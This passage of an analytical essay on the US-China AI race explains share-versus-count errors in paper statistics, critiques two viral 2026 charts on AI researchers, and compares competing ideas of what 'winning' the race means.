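- 2024: 10% × 258,000 = 25,800 papers

The country's share fell by half, from 20% to 10%, but it published 26% more papers because the total grew from 102,000 to 258,000. Its output would have shrunk only if its share had fallen below 7.9% (20% × 102,000 / 258,000).

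In Hung's figures, the United States' share of AI research fell from 15.6% in 2015 to 12.0% in 2025. If the world total grew by about the same factor in that decade as it did between 2013 and 2024, American output still nearly doubled.

Reporters can easily confuse a country's share of papers with its number of papers. Quartz wrote that American authors' papers at AAAI had fallen between 2010 and 2017 while Chinese authors' papers had more than doubled. The conference was growing quickly in those years, so it seems more likely that the American share fell than that the number of American papers did.

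A falling share can still matter if a government wants its researchers to influence which problems the field works on, because share measures their weight relative to everyone else. To find out whether its universities are producing less, the government should look at the number of papers.

### Two charts from July 2026

In July 2026 two charts about AI talent spread widely on the Chinese internet, and many people concluded that Chinese AI had overtaken American AI in every respect. In *中国AI真的超过美国了吗？*, a commentary on a Chinese news site, 席春迎 (2026) explained why the charts did not support that conclusion.

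The first chart showed China passing the United States by 2025 as the place where most top AI researchers worked. According to its source note, it was based on where first authors of NeurIPS papers worked. In machine learning the first author usually did most of the work and is often a doctoral student, so this measure probably favours countries with large university groups.

The second chart showed that 47% of top AI researchers earned their first degree in China. 席春迎 points out that many people who shared it overlooked the words "first degree". A researcher who studied in Beijing and now works at OpenAI counts towards China on this chart, although their work benefits an American company.

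The charts also seem to come from different years. The first refers to 2025, while the 47% in the second is close to the figure for the 2022 conference. In September, the Carnegie Endowment published data for 2025 showing that the share with a Chinese first degree had risen to 57%. The second chart therefore understated how many leading researchers China trains, although readers also read too much into that number.

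The charts alone don't show that Chinese AI has overtaken American AI. That conclusion assumes that NeurIPS authors represent everyone who matters in AI, including people at secretive companies, which is doubtful. It also assumes that the number of researchers determines how good a country's AI is, and that chips and money make little difference, although the United States has far more of both. Those two assumptions are almost certainly wrong.

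席春迎 avoids this mistake but makes other claims that go beyond the evidence. In the commentary, 席春迎 describes Chinese scientists returning from the United States and expects movement between the two countries to become more balanced. Some prominent scientists have returned, but the Carnegie Endowment found that the flow was still largely towards the United States. 席春迎 also says the United States has the strongest system for original innovation, without offering any measure of it.

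### Is there a finishing line?

Every ranking has a first place, even when the thing it measures has no end point. China can lead in AI papers year after year without having won a race. A race has a winner only if something happens at the finish that later arrivals cannot undo.

People who speak of an AI race have different finishes in mind, and they recommend different policies as a result.

| What "winning" means | Who has argued for it | Policy that follows | What would measure it |
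|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching AGI first | Some Biden officials; Dario Amodei of Anthropic | Keep advanced chips from China | The best models, including secret ones |
| Making the world depend on American technology | David Sacks; Nvidia | Sell chips widely | Market share abroad |
| Using AI throughout the economy | China's AI+ Initiative | Encourage industries to adopt AI | Adoption and productivity |

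The first two policies contradict each other. At an Axios event in September 2025, Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, head of the chipmaker AMD, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay under export controls but wanted to spread American technology more widely. Both could call their policy a way to beat China, so a government cannot choose a policy from the word "race" alone. Counts of papers and patents do not directly measure any of the three finishes.

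The gap of several months between Chinese and American models has the same problem. The gap would be decisive if the first AGI quickly gave its owner overwhelming power. Rendall and colleagues suggest that if automated research turned a small lead into a huge one, the leader's AI might be able to find a rival's nuclear submarines or block its missiles. They also cite James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts, and others who expect spies to pass on any breakthrough.

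An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, gives a similar reason for scepticism. It argues that if an American laboratory reached superintelligence, Chinese ones would probably follow closely, much as other countries followed the United States in building the atomic bomb, so there is "no race with a clear end point". The comparison is helpful but limited, because a superintelligent system, unlike a bomb, could design a better version of itself.

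A late entrant should care less about its own rank than about whether the first country to reach AGI would gain permanent control. If it would, South Korea's plan to build a model a few months behind the frontier would bring little security. If AI develops more like electricity, many countries can benefit without having been first, and a few months' delay does them little harm. He and Heeks complain that the image of a cold war between two powers leaves out such countries, and they call for more research on what those countries are doing.
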